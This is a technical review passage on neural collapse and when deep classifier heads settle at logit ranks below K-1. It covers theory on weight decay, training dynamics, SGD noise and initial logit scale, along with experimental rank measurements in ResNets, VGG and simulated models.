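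They also explain why a constant weight decay would not give exact neural collapse. Suppose the features are a small distance ε from the simplex. Closing this distance lowers the rest of the loss by an amount of order ε², but the weights needed add a decay penalty of order ε. For small enough ε the penalty exceeds the reduction, so the optimum stops short of the simplex. The same happens if the decay shrinks at one common rate in every layer, including the last. This exception matters in practice because transformers normally have two matrices in the feed-forward part of each block, and engineers tend to use the same weight decay throughout. The argument shows that the optimum then isn't exactly neural collapse, but not that it has a lower rank, and Súkeník and colleagues leave its structure open.

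The construction is also far too large to explain networks of ordinary size. With 50,000 images, a width of 64, weight decay of 0.005 and paths that keep a cosine of at most 0.9 with the other images, the proof's bound on the penalty for moving the images falls below 1 only when each image has about 500 million blocks to itself. Real networks can move many examples at once, presumably with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem does not show how much smaller.

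Experiments at modest depth are therefore more informative about practice. Súkeník and colleagues trained ResNets and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 epochs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a two-class set of film reviews. The collapse measures improved with depth, roughly as a power of the number of blocks. When the blocks had two matrices and the weight decay was constant, the measures on MNIST hardly changed with depth, as the ε argument predicts. No data set had more than ten classes, and with two classes the simplex already has the minimum rank. The theorems also include the penalty in the loss, whereas AdamW applies weight decay separately, so the results do not carry over directly to transformers trained with AdamW.

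### Replacing free features with real inputs

Much of the case for neural collapse depends on the unconstrained features model, which has no inputs and, with weight decay, penalises the features directly. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, object to both simplifications. Depending on the inputs, a real network may need only small weights to produce some features and very large weights to produce others. Wu and Mondelli, in *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025), add that gradient descent changes free features differently from a network's features, so the model is a poor guide to how collapse comes about. They instead analyse a three-layer network with squared-error loss, and establish only that the features of examples in the same class converge.

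Jacot and colleagues get further with a network whose last two or more layers are linear. If the network nearly fits its labels and the linear layers are nearly balanced, the features entering the last matrix have almost no component that this matrix would discard. Examples of the same class have nearly the same output, so they must also have nearly the same features. Jacot and colleagues prove that gradient descent with weight decay reaches this state if the first layer is at least as wide as the number of training examples, no later layer is wider than the one before it, the activation is a smooth variant of leaky ReLU, and the initial weights, learning rate and decay are suitable. Training first fits the labels, and then weight decay slowly balances the layers.

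The right angles between class means need a further argument. When linear layers are balanced, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value in each layer is the L-th root of the ratio for their product, where L is the number of layers. If the ratio for the product is 100, the ratio in each layer is 2.5 with five layers and 1.26 with twenty. A deep linear head therefore makes the last matrix nearly a rotation, and the class means nearly perpendicular. This requires the ratio for the whole product to stay bounded as layers are added. Jacot and colleagues prove that it does at global optima, and give a weaker guarantee for solutions that stay stable at large learning rates. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the class means of the last layer became closer to perpendicular as the linear head got deeper.

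This result shows that gradient descent on real inputs can produce collapse. It cannot show that cross-entropy training favours rank K-1 over rank 2, because the loss is squared error, which forces the logits to have rank K and every linear layer in the head to have at least that rank. For the same reason, it does not contradict the claim that deep linear heads favour low rank, although it appears to.

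For cross-entropy, the theorem of Min and colleagues on two-layer ReLU networks does start from real inputs, and its conclusion depends on them. Features of the same class share a direction, but their lengths vary with the input. The rows of the last weight matrix form an exact simplex only if all the classes are equally easy to separate from the origin. Normalising the feature lengths would collapse each class to a single point.

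The 2025 theorem of Súkeník and colleagues answers some of the criticism by deriving the free-features model from a network with inputs. But the result holds only at the optimum, in the limit of infinite depth, and for the L = 1 version of the model. It does not cover training, and it does not support the deep version without skip connections, on which the low-rank theorems rest. Critics of neural collapse who rely on that deep version therefore face the same objection about free features and have a weaker reply to it.

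### The rarity of low-rank solutions

Defenders of neural collapse can accept that it is not the global optimum of a deep plain head and still argue that low-rank solutions rarely appear in standard training. Garrod and colleagues grant much of this. They note that even in deep heads with weight decay, where neural collapse is provably suboptimal, experimenters had to use strong decay to prevent it. This is a serious point for anyone predicting the rank of an actual classifier, because a solution's objective value helps little if training seldom finds that solution.

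The counter-reply is that a common solution may not be optimal. Neural collapse is still a local optimum in these heads, so a network that starts close enough will stay there, and large widths make such starts more likely. How often it appears would therefore depend on how the weights are initialized. Most of the well-known experiments on neural collapse also don't help to decide between the two views. The ResNets and DenseNets in them end in a single weight matrix, for which both views predict rank K-1. The views disagree about classifiers that end in several plain layers and have at least four classes, and few of those experiments used such classifiers.

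## The view that the training path, and not the optimum, sets the rank

The third view is that the initial weights and the training procedure determine which of several stable arrangements a deep plain head reaches. The most precise evidence comes from a special case of the unconstrained features model, where one can follow each singular value of the logit matrix from the start of training.

### Training that changes only the singular values

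With squared-error loss, suitable starting weights make a linear network easy to analyse, because training then changes the singular values of its output matrix and leaves the singular vectors fixed. The softmax normally breaks this pattern. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* gives a start that preserves it under cross-entropy when K is a power of two. The start uses a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and -1s with perpendicular columns. For four classes the columns are

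(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, -1, 1, -1), (1, 1, -1, -1), (1, -1, -1, 1)

The first column only adds a constant to all the logits. Each of the others splits the classes into two equal halves, such as classes 1 and 3 against classes 2 and 4. With K classes there are K-1 splits, and each has its own singular value in the logit matrix. Let a_1, ..., a_(K-1) be these singular values divided by K√n. The gap between the correct logit and a wrong one is then twice the sum of the a_i over the splits that separate the two classes. Any two classes are separated by K/2 splits, so under neural collapse, where every a_i equals the same value a, every gap equals Ka. If some of the a_i are zero, the logit matrix has a lower rank.

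Every column of this logit matrix contains the same K numbers in a different order, so after the softmax every column contains the same K probabilities, also in a different order. The probability matrix has the same singular vectors as the logits. The gradient also has these singular vectors, so it changes only the a_i.

If the layers are balanced, each of the L+1 matrices contributes a factor of a_i^(1/(L+1)). The gradient for one factor is proportional to the product of the other L factors, a_i^(L/(L+1)). A change in that factor changes a_i by the same product again. With a suitable unit of time, this gives

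da_i/dt = q_i × a_i^(2L/(L+1))

where q_i is twice the total probability that the network gives to wrong classes on the other side of split i from the correct class. When the logits are near zero, every class has probability 1/K and half the classes are on the other side, so q_i is 1. As a_i grows, those classes lose probability, and to first order q_i falls to 1 - a_i. For small logits the equation is therefore

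da_i/dt = a_i^(2L/(L+1)) × (1 - a_i)

### How depth makes unequal modes diverge

Dividing both sides by a_i gives the relative growth rate of each singular value, a_i^((L-1)/(L+1)) × (1 - a_i). When L is 1, the first factor equals 1 and the rate is 1 - a_i, so smaller singular values grow faster in relative terms and catch up. When L is larger, the first factor increases with a_i. For small logits this outweighs the decrease in the second factor, so larger singular values grow faster in relative terms.

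Two singular values that start at 0.0004 and 0.0001 have a ratio of 4. By the time the larger one reaches 0.01, the ratio is 3.97 if L is 1 and 36 if L is 3. Garrod and colleagues call the growth in the ratio a rich-get-richer effect. It gives the logit matrix an approximately low rank before the network has fitted any labels.

For L = 1, *Diagonalizing the Softmax* proves that training reaches neural collapse from any start of this kind in which all the a_i are positive. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, one measure of distance from collapse, falls throughout training, but other measures can rise for a long time. With eight classes, four a_i at 1 and three at 0.001, the squared distance from equal shares falls briefly and then rises for the rest of the plotted run, because the path first approaches a low-rank saddle. With two or four classes, this distance always falls.

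Progress is slow even near collapse. In the equation for L = 1, halving a small relative imbalance requires the common value a to grow by log 2, or 0.69. That raises every gap by 0.69K and cuts the loss by a factor of about 2^K, which is 65,536 for 16 classes. The gradient shrinks along with the loss, so a run can end while the network still has much of its initial imbalance.

For L above 1, Garrod and colleagues prove that the direction of neural collapse is stable only when the sum of the a_i exceeds

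(L-1)(K-1)/(L+1)

and unstable below that. The threshold comes from two opposing effects. Suppose all the a_i equal a, except that one is larger by a small amount δ and the others are slightly smaller to compensate. The power of a_i speeds up that one's relative growth by a fraction (L-1)/(L+1) × δ/a. But the wrong classes on the other side of its split have lost probability, which slows it by a fraction δ. The second effect is stronger once a exceeds (L-1)/(L+1), and there are K-1 singular values to add up.

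With L = 3 and 16 classes, the threshold is 7.5, so each a_i has to exceed 0.5. At 0.5, the gaps are 8 and the loss is about 0.005. So in this model, neural collapse is unstable until long after the network labels every example correctly.

The same calculation shows how much an imbalance grows on the way. If the common value rises from a_0 to a, a small relative imbalance is multiplied by

(a/a_0)^((L-1)/(L+1)) × exp(a_0 - a)

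For a starting value of 0.001, the imbalance grows by a factor of at most 14 when L is 3 and 107 when L is 10. An initial imbalance of 1% therefore stays modest in the shallower head but grows beyond the range where the formula is valid in the deeper one.

Some low-rank directions are also stable above a threshold of their own. In the four-class case, suppose two of the three singular values are equal and large, and the third is a fraction x of their size. Nearly all the remaining error is then on two wrong classes, each separated from the correct class by only one of the larger splits. The third split separates both from the correct class, so its q is about twice as large as the others'. The third singular value catches up if 2x^((L-1)/(L+1)) is greater than 1, which is always true for L = 1 but requires x to be above 1/4 for L = 3 and above 0.43 for L = 10. Below that fraction it keeps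 falling further behind, and the network approaches the solution with two opposite pairs, which has rank 2.

In one simulation with L = 2 and 16 classes, Garrod and colleagues drew the initial singular values at random and scaled them to sum to 0.001. Many shrank to almost nothing relative to the total before the logits became large, and the network stayed at a low-rank solution. A Hadamard start is very special, but its path is a path of gradient flow, so an instability along it is an instability of the full model. This does not show how often ordinary random weights lead to low rank. Garrod and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments that started from small random weights, including with numbers of classes that are not powers of two, but they have no proof for that case.

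### Why wide layers favour neural collapse

The rich-get-richer effect needs an initial inequality to amplify, and wide random layers provide very little. Garrod and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian initial weights, as the width grows and the weights shrink, the first change in the logits is proportional to the simplex matrix S with each column repeated n times.

By the chain rule, this movement is a sum of L+1 terms, one for each matrix that changes. Each term is the difference between the labels and the predicted probabilities, multiplied on both sides by products of the form WW^T. In a wide random layer the rows of W are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths, so these products are close to multiples of the identity matrix and hardly change the difference except in scale. When the predictions are uniform, each column of the difference has 1 - 1/K for the correct class and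 -1/K for every other class, which is a column of S.

The typical cosine between two random rows is about 1/√d, or 0.14 for a width of 50 and 0.01 for a width of 10,000. Wider layers therefore begin with more equal singular values, so depth has less inequality to amplify. A smaller initial scale has the opposite effect, since a has further to grow before collapse becomes stable. In Garrod and colleagues' experiments with the deep model, wider layers brought the first movement closer to the simplex and raised the effective rank at the end of training. The theorem describes only the start of training, and the rest of their explanation is an argument from continuity.

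Garrod and Keating had earlier proposed a different reason why width matters, based on how many sets of weights give the same logits. Rotating the vectors that pass between two layers changes both weight matrices but not their product. A logit matrix of rank r uses r perpendicular directions between each pair of adjacent matrices, and in a wide layer these can point almost anywhere. The set of weights that produce it therefore has roughly Lrd dimensions. Neural collapse has rank K-1, and they prove that the ratio of the dimension of its set of weights to that of a rank-r solution rises with width towards (K-1)/r. For ten classes, this limit is 4.5 against the polygon, which has rank 2, and 1.8 against the pairs, which have rank 5.

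They also compare the curvature of the loss at neural collapse and at the pairs. As weight decay goes to zero, both solutions become flat and the ratio of their curvatures approaches a constant, so neither gains a growing advantage from flatness. In experiments with L = 2, ten classes and ten runs per setting, collapse became more frequent as they widened the layers or weakened the weight decay.

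Garrod and Keating call this explanation heuristic. A set of solutions with more dimensions doesn't necessarily attract more starting points, and they still found low-rank solutions at widths where the collapsed set was larger. They expected a full account to require an analysis of the training dynamics from the initial weights, and the later theorem partly provides one.

### Leaving the origin in a ReLU network

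A network with very small initial weights starts near the origin, where all weights are zero, which is a saddle in deep networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies how gradient flow leaves this saddle. Near the origin, the loss is almost linear in the network's outputs whatever the loss function, so the results apply to cross-entropy. The direction of the weights changes much faster than their length, so it has time to settle while the weights are still tiny. The weights then grow quickly along this "escape direction". The analysis concentrates on the fastest escape direction.

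In the fastest direction, the deeper layers are close to rank one. For layer number ℓ, the share of the squared singular values that lies outside the largest is at most

8c / (√ℓ - c)

where c depends on the data and on the escape speed, and ℓ must exceed c². As in the argument of Timor and colleagues, a layer with a fixed Frobenius norm passes on less of the signal if its rank is above one, so a network that escapes quickly cannot afford many such layers. Adding rank-one layers at the end, by contrast, never lowers the best speed.

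The first layers can have higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues give an example with a three-layer network and eight points spaced evenly on a circle, with alternating labels. The best direction with rank one in every layer has a speed of 0.414, but a direction whose first layer has rank two reaches 0.5. Wider networks found the faster direction more often.

The bound is also very loose. It restricts the rank only when it drops below 1, which requires ℓ to be more than 81c². For the eight points and a speed of 0.5, c is about 38, so the bound has no effect until roughly 115,000 layers. A higher speed in deeper networks would reduce this number, but the theorem is probably of little use for networks of ordinary depth, where experiments are better evidence. In a six-layer network that Bantzis and colleagues trained on MNIST from small weights, one singular value dominated every layer after the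 first escape, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant singular value appeared towards the end of training.

With three or more classes, training cannot stop after the first escape, because rank-one logits can predict at most two classes. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that training then moves from saddle to saddle, increasing the bottleneck rank until it reaches the smallest rank that fits the data. If so, a classifier trained from a small initialisation would rise in rank from below and stop well short of K-1. So far the theory covers only the first saddle. It also assumes that gradient descent finds the fastest escape direction. Finding that direction is NP-hard even for shallow networks, so it may require exponentially many neurons in the worst case.

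### Small logits and the softmax

The initial size of the logits can matter even when the weights are not close to zero. Masarczyk and colleagues control it with the softmax temperature T, which divides the logits before the softmax. Training at T = 10 is like starting with logits ten times smaller. The predicted probabilities are then nearly equal, every example has a loss close to log K, and the network has to enlarge its logits to reduce the loss.

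A product of two matrices can grow because their singular values grow, or because the strongest output directions of the first align with the strongest input directions of the second. Masarczyk and colleagues found that this alignment occurred early in training, in many layers at once, in networks with small initial logits, but was almost absent in networks at the usual temperature. The effect of alignment compounds with depth. If the largest singular value is 1.5 in each of eight aligned layers, a signal along that direction grows about 26-fold, compared with about twofold if the value is 1.1. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, only the top direction aligned at first. Two more singular values began to grow around epoch 8, while the others stayed small.

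Once features have low rank, it is harder for training to add directions. The gradient of a layer's weight matrix is a product whose last factor is the transposed matrix of the layer's input features, so the gradient's rank cannot exceed the rank of those features. In the experiments, the effective ranks of the gradients and the features fell together.

Training can still succeed, because the softmax raises the rank of low-rank logits as they grow. When Masarczyk and colleagues scaled up random matrices of rank 1 to 5, the rank after the softmax rose with the scale. They also prove a bound which implies that, with one example from each of K classes, the probability matrix has rank K if the inner products of each class's probability vector with those of the other classes sum to less than 1/K. For ten classes, a probability of 95 per cent on the correct class is enough if the rest is spread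 evenly over the other classes.

Garrod and colleagues' equation describes a similar process, in which starting from smaller values leaves more room for unequal growth. But the two accounts don't fully match. Masarczyk and colleagues lowered the rank in ResNets, which have a single weight matrix after the body (L = 1), and in that case the free-features model predicts that the singular values even out. The alignment they observed must therefore arise in the body's layers, which that model leaves out. Other design choices also change the initial logits. Wider layers make them larger, and VGG-19 starts with smaller logits than ResNets, which Masarczyk and colleagues give as the reason it reaches compressed features at the usual temperature.

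### Small batches and weight decay

SGD estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, which adds noise. Combined with weight decay, this noise can lower the rank in two ways.

The first is a one-way jump between solutions. Weight decay adds a term proportional to -a_i to the growth equation. When L is above 1, the loss gradient term scales with a power of a_i greater than 1, so the decay term is larger when a_i is small enough. A singular value below some threshold therefore shrinks to zero and cannot grow back. When L is 1, both terms are proportional to a_i, so there is no such threshold.

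*Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2024) proves a version of this for linear networks with at least three weight matrices. The task is matrix completion, in which the network must reproduce the known entries of a partly unknown matrix. With a small enough learning rate, SGD has zero probability of leaving the region around solutions of rank r or less, but always has some probability of entering it. It can enter when, by chance, it samples entries from only r columns for a long time. The weights for the other columns then receive no gradient, and weight decay removes them.

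Such a lucky run is extremely unlikely in ordinary training. The theorem's lower bound on its probability is (r/m)^T, where m is the smaller dimension of the matrix and T is roughly one over the product of the learning rate and the decay strength. Wang and Jacot expect a similar result for classification when SGD samples from the same r classes for T steps. With ten classes, r = 2, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, T is about 20,000 and the bound is about 10^-14,000. They acknowledge that the waiting times can be absurdly long, but think the bound is loose. Their theorem also assumes that SGD draws each example independently. In practice, engineers usually shuffle the data and use every example once per epoch, which limits how long SGD can keep drawing from the same few classes.

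Wang and Jacot observed jumps to lower rank when the noise was strong. They used a 2-by-2 matrix with known entries 1, 0.25 and 1, whose missing entry must be 4 for the matrix to have rank one. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a decay strength of 0.1, a network of three matrices jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. Those settings are too noisy to fit the known entries, so they then switched to smaller values. In a harder version, all five networks with four matrices jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five with three matrices did. If the noise continues indefinitely, the theorem implies that the rank eventually falls to one or less, even if fitting the data requires a higher rank.

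The second mechanism needs no luck. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, start from the fact that, for a fully connected layer, the gradient from a single example is the product of a column and a row, and so has rank one. A batch of B examples gives a gradient of rank at most B. Each step of SGD also multiplies the old weights by 1 - 2μλ, where μ is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. After n steps, the weight matrix is therefore

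(1 - 2μλ)^n × (the matrix n steps ago) + (a matrix of rank at most nB)

The first term fades exponentially. Galanti and colleagues conclude that, late in training, the weight matrix divided by its norm lies within a distance ε of a matrix of rank at most

mB log(2/ε) / (2μλ)

where m is 1 for a fully connected layer and the number of image patches for a convolutional one. The proof assumes that the norm of the weights settles, in the sense that the ratio between successive norms tends to 1, which they checked in experiments. It makes no assumption about the data or about how well the network fits them, and applies to any differentiable loss.

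For common settings, the bound is far too large to restrict the rank. With B = 128, μ = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, it allows a rank of 3.8 million. To get a meaningful bound, Galanti and colleagues trained a network of width 10,000 with batches of 6 and weight decay of 0.008, which gives about 7,100 for ε = 0.3.

Their experiments are much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. In ResNet-18 networks trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the average rank of the weight matrices. Without weight decay, batch size had little effect on the rank. A VGG-16 network and a small vision transformer behaved similarly.

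This result concerns weights and implies little about the rank of the features or logits. A ReLU after a low-rank weight matrix can raise the rank again, and a bound of several thousand allows a rank of either 2 or K-1 for any usual number of classes. The approximation also allows an error of ε, so it can leave out weak directions that separate some of the classes. The mechanism may remove unused directions left over from the initial weights, but it doesn't explain why a network would use fewer than K-1 directions for its classes.

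### Evidence against a general preference for low rank

Gradient descent does not always find a low-rank solution when one exists. Timor and colleagues show this for a network with two ReLU neurons, two outputs and squared-error loss. The training data are two inputs in the plane, at an angle between 90 and 180 degrees, and two target vectors that are not multiples of each other. The network can fit these data perfectly with a first-layer weight matrix of rank 1, if the two neurons have opposite weight vectors and each responds to only one input. But they prove that if gradient flow from small initial weights reaches zero loss, the first layer has rank 2.

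Once a neuron responds to only one input, its weights can move only in the direction of that input. They start small, so they end up pointing roughly towards it. The inputs are less than 180 degrees apart, so the two weight vectors cannot become opposite. Timor and colleagues also prove that the matrix stays clearly away from rank one with a probability that depends only on the angle between the inputs. For an angle just above 90 degrees, this probability is at least one in eight.

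They then trained such a network 288 times on two inputs about 90.6 degrees apart. Only 79 runs reached a loss below 0.0001, and in all of them both weight matrices had rank 2, with stable ranks well above 1. The other 209 runs are not evidence about the rank of solutions that fit the data.

A related debate in matrix factorisation is whether a norm or the rank describes the solutions gradient descent tends to find. In this problem, one trains a product of matrices with squared-error loss to match some known entries or measurements of a larger matrix. As Timor and colleagues recount, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that a product of two matrices tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues examined deeper products in 2019. In 2020, Razin and Cohen argued that norms may not explain the bias at all, and conjectured that gradient descent tends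 to minimise rank instead. Li and colleagues refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture the same year, and gave evidence that training from small weights is greedy, fitting the data as well as it can at rank one before moving to rank two, and so on.

Wang and Jacot's 2-by-2 matrix shows that minimizing rank and minimizing nuclear norm can give different completions. Filling the missing entry with 4 gives rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 4.25. Filling it with 0.25 gives the smallest possible nuclear norm, 2, but a matrix of rank 2. In their experiments with weight decay and deeper matrix products, full-batch gradient descent almost always filled in a small value and reached rank 2 when the known off-diagonal entry was small. Greedy low-rank learning is therefore a tendency of training from small initial weights in particular problems, and a network can still settle at a higher rank than the task requires.

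Results for squared-error loss carry over to cross-entropy best at the start of training. When the logits are near zero, both losses are almost linear in them, and *Diagonalizing the Softmax* shows that the singular values then follow the same kind of S-shaped curve under both. Later in training, each singular value under squared error approaches its own finite target independently of the others, and the targets fix the rank of the logits at K, whereas under cross-entropy the singular values affect one another and grow without limit. A norm still describes the possible end points, which are the KKT points of the max-margin problem, but the path determines which of them the network approaches.

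The two-point example probably carries over to cross-entropy. Under any loss, a neuron that responds to only one input moves only along that input. To label two inputs from different classes, a rank-one first layer again needs weight vectors that point in opposite directions. Because the weights grow without limit under cross-entropy, each neuron would turn fully towards its own input, but the two weight vectors would still be less than 180 degrees apart.

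## Do trained networks fall below the neural-collapse rank?

Some trained classifiers end with a rank below K-1, though mostly under unusual settings. Experimenters have produced them by adding a head of several plain layers to a standard network, usually with far more weight decay than normal, or by starting training with very small logits. Residual networks trained normally have logits of rank K-1 or close to it. How much the exceptions count against neural collapse depends on which matrix the experimenters measured and how they counted its singular values.

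### Simulated heads

Low rank is easiest to look for in the free-features model, because it involves no image data. Súkeník and colleagues simulated ReLU heads in this model, and with ten classes the heads ended at ranks between 5 and 8. With 15 classes and L = 4, stronger weight decay lowered the average rank. Very weak decay sometimes led to neural collapse, and very strong decay never did. Wider layers made collapse more likely. Collapse has a higher loss than the low-rank solutions in these heads, so the wide networks finished with a larger training loss than the narrow ones, even though they could represent every solution the narrow ones could. Garrod and Keating found the same effects of width and decay with cross-entropy and no ReLUs.

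In Garrod and colleagues' simulations with ten classes and a width of 100, the entropy-based effective rank of the logits fell steadily as L increased. But individual runs varied widely. Two runs with L = 3 and the same width ended at effective ranks of 8.9 and 4.3, so the random starting weights can determine whether a run ends near the neural-collapse rank or at about half of it.

The trend with depth is clearest for the Hadamard initialization, in which each singular value corresponds to one split of the classes into halves. With 16 classes, the average effective rank after long training was 15 for L = 1 and approached 4 in the deepest models. Four is the lowest possible value because it takes four splits to tell 16 classes apart. In the same setting with L = 3, larger initial values led to a higher final rank.

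### Image classifiers with an added head

Súkeník and colleagues attached a fully connected ReLU head, with four layers of width 64, to ResNet20, a small residual network, and trained it with squared-error loss. To stay close to the model, they first penalised only the head's weights and the features entering it. The decay strength was 0.005 for the weights and 0.000005 for the features, which is small because the feature penalty adds up over 5,000 images per class. In five runs on CIFAR-10, the class-mean matrices had rank 5 or 6, compared with 10 for neural collapse under this loss. Within each run, all the intermediate layers had the same rank. Gradient descent even found the graph solution, in which each class is an edge between two of five vertices.

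They then applied ordinary weight decay to every weight in a network with a five-layer head. The class-mean matrix of the third layer had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10, with a decay strength of 0.08, and rank 5 to 7 on MNIST, with 0.04. The CIFAR-10 value is 800 times the 0.0001 that Masarczyk and colleagues used to train their ResNets. With weaker decay, the class means on CIFAR-10 kept their full rank. The simplex also has rank 9, so the CIFAR-10 result is a small reduction at best. The reduction on MNIST is more substantial, and there the network again reached the graph solution.

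Effective rank was lowest in the middle of the head. On CIFAR-10, the five layers had effective ranks of 8.96, 7.46, 6.88, 7.04 and 7.73, from first to last. Measuring only the last layer would therefore have understated the drop in rank.

Squared error forces the logits to have rank 10, so no reduction can appear there. Garrod and Keating instead used cross-entropy to train a ResNet20 body with a head of three linear layers of width 64. They set the weight penalty to 0.005 and made the feature penalty 5,000 times smaller. The logits had 4 singular values above 10^-6 on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10, compared with the 9 expected under neural collapse.

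These are about the ranks that the free-features model suggests. For L = 3, the sum that sets the weight penalty at a margin of 1 is 9 for the simplex and 6.9 for the rank-4 arrangement based on pairs of letters. At rank 3, spreading ten class vectors as evenly as possible over an ordinary sphere puts the closest two about 66 degrees apart, and the sum is then at most 7.1. So gradient descent, in a network with real images as inputs, ended at ranks where the model has solutions with a smaller penalty than the simplex. But the penalty in these runs was copied from the model. With ordinary decay on all weights, at a strength of 0.01, Garrod and Keating still found low-rank logits on CIFAR-10 that did not form a simplex, though that decay is a hundred times stronger than the one Masarczyk and colleagues used.

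The type of penalty may also explain why MNIST gave the lower rank under ordinary decay but CIFAR-10 gave the lower rank, by one, when only the head and its input features were penalised. In the second case the body's weights are not penalised, so the body can map any image to any feature vector. The difficulty of the images should therefore hardly matter, and a difference of one is probably chance. Ordinary decay also penalises the body's weights, and some arrangements of the classes may need much larger weights there than others, especially for harder images.

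### Heads without weight decay

Garrod and colleagues trained ResNet20 without the penalty. They used ReLU heads of one to eight layers, each 50 units wide, and trained for 4,000 epochs on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10. Batches of 10,000 images kept the noise low, and every network reached about 100 per cent training accuracy early on. With a single layer, the effective rank of the mean logit matrix was close to 9 on both data sets, as all three views predict. The rank fell as they added layers, and fell further on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. For three-layer heads, increasing the width from 50 to 200 generally raised the rank.

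This is the best evidence that depth lowers the rank of a real classifier, because no penalty can have caused the change and all the networks fit their training data. It also partly answers Masarczyk and colleagues' objection that earlier low-rank results needed both extra layers and strong weight decay, although the extra layers are still necessary.

Logits can have a low effective rank even when their rank is high. For example, if they have three singular values of 1 and six of 0.05, their rank is 9 but their effective rank is 4.3. The direction of the weights changes so slowly late in training that such a spectrum may still be far from its limit after 5,000 epochs. The experiment therefore shows that deep heads make the singular values more unequal, but not that training converges to a solution of rank 4 or 5.

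### Ordinary classifiers with small initial logits

Masarczyk and colleagues measured standard networks without an added head. They trained each twice with cross-entropy, once normally and once with a high softmax temperature. The table shows how many singular values of the logit matrix exceeded a threshold, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Data | Normal training | Small initial logits |
|---|---|---|---|
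| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 99 | 59 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-100 | 99 | 72 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 73 | 45 |
| ResNet34 | ImageNet-100 | 99 | 42 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-100 | 99 | 27 |
| ResNet34 | ImageNet-1k | 512 | 122 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-1k | 947 | 128 |

With normal training, the ResNets reached the neural-collapse rank on both data sets with a hundred classes. ResNet34 has only 512 features, too few for a simplex over the thousand classes of ImageNet-1k, and its logits there had rank 512. Starting training with small logits reduced the rank by between a quarter and almost nine tenths. ResNet50 on ImageNet-100 ended with rank 27, well below the 50 needed to place the classes in opposite pairs. All these ranks are still far above the minimum of 2.

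Raising the temperature lowered the rank only at extreme values. In a finer sweep for ResNet34 on CIFAR-100, the rank was still 99 at a temperature of 10, then fell to 90 at 100 and 61 at 200. On CIFAR-10, the rank was 9 for every network, including a ResNet18 trained at a temperature of 1,000. When Masarczyk and colleagues applied squared error to the softmax outputs instead of cross-entropy, the rank of ResNet34 on CIFAR-100 fell only from 99 to 95.

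VGG-19 is the only network in the table clearly below K-1 in normal training without a width limit forcing it there. It has no skip connections and ends in three fully connected layers, the kind of head for which the low-rank theorems predict a reduction. Masarczyk and colleagues instead attribute the low rank to its small initial logits. When they lowered the temperature until the initial logits of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 matched those of ResNet18, the compression moved to later layers, but the two networks still learned different solutions, so both explanations may be right. Garrod and colleagues add that VGG showed the weakest convergence in the original neural-collapse experiments, where most of the networks had skip connections.

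The counts also depend on the threshold below which a singular value is treated as zero. Masarczyk and colleagues used PyTorch's default, which is the largest singular value times the larger dimension of the matrix times the rounding error of the arithmetic. In single precision, this drops every direction weaker than about 0.6 per cent of the strongest for 50,000 images, and 1.2 per cent for the 100,000 images they used on ImageNet-1k. Garrod and Keating's cut-off of 10^-6 is much lower, so a network with 128 directions by the PyTorch default could have several hundred by theirs. The threshold may also explain part of the gap between 947 and 999.

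### Why residual networks fell short

The reductions in ResNets are a difficulty for the neural-collapse view because the 2025 theorem for deep residual networks makes collapse the optimum, though the theorem doesn't strictly cover ResNet34 or ResNet50. The main theorem requires one weight layer per block, but ResNet34 has two and ResNet50 has three. It also describes the limit of infinitely many blocks, while both networks have only 16. Their optimum might therefore differ from a simplex.

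Depth cannot be the whole explanation, however. The same ResNet34, with the same 16 blocks and the same normalisation, reached rank 99 at the normal temperature. On CIFAR-100 the temperature was the only setting that changed. (On ImageNet, Masarczyk and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate and the number of epochs.)

In the simplest model, a higher temperature doesn't favour intermediate ranks either. With L = 1, dividing the logits by T has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the weight decay by T. The optimum is a simplex or zero at any strength of decay, so its rank is K-1 or 0. The network with rank 27 must therefore have stopped somewhere other than the optimum, whatever the temperature.

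Early training is the more likely cause. In ResNet34 on CIFAR-100, the logits had low rank from the start and kept it, since the network could fit most labels by enlarging its logits instead of adding directions. Experiments with fully connected networks support this explanation. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks with eight hidden layers on CIFAR-10, without weight decay, from several kinds of random starting weights. Smaller initial logits led to a lower rank in the last hidden layer. When they used the temperature to give all the networks equally small initial logits, the final ranks were nearly the same. Lowering the temperature did not prevent low rank in networks with very small starting weights, whose features already had low rank before training.

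An early imbalance could also last, because the singular values of the L = 1 model become equal only very slowly. Weight decay should speed up the correction, but most of the networks in the table never reached perfect training accuracy, partly because of strong data augmentation (random cropping and similar changes to the images). Some of the missing rank may come from classes that the networks had not yet learned to separate.

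The evidence on normalisation is mixed. Adding layer normalisation to the fully connected networks prevented the loss of rank despite small initial logits. The ResNets lost rank even though they have batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its average and spread over a batch. Masarczyk and colleagues think the position of the normalisation layers relative to the logits matters, but they did not vary it in the ResNets.

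### Following the rank through training

Most of these measurements come from the end of training. In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) recorded the rank of each layer's activations at intervals during training in 4,084 small networks trained on a synthetic regression task and 306 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In the regression runs, 43 per cent kept a stable rank above 1.5 throughout. Only 5 per cent fell below that level and recovered, the closest match to the conjecture that rank rises step by step from one. These runs test the conjecture only loosely because they used 32 training examples and squared error.

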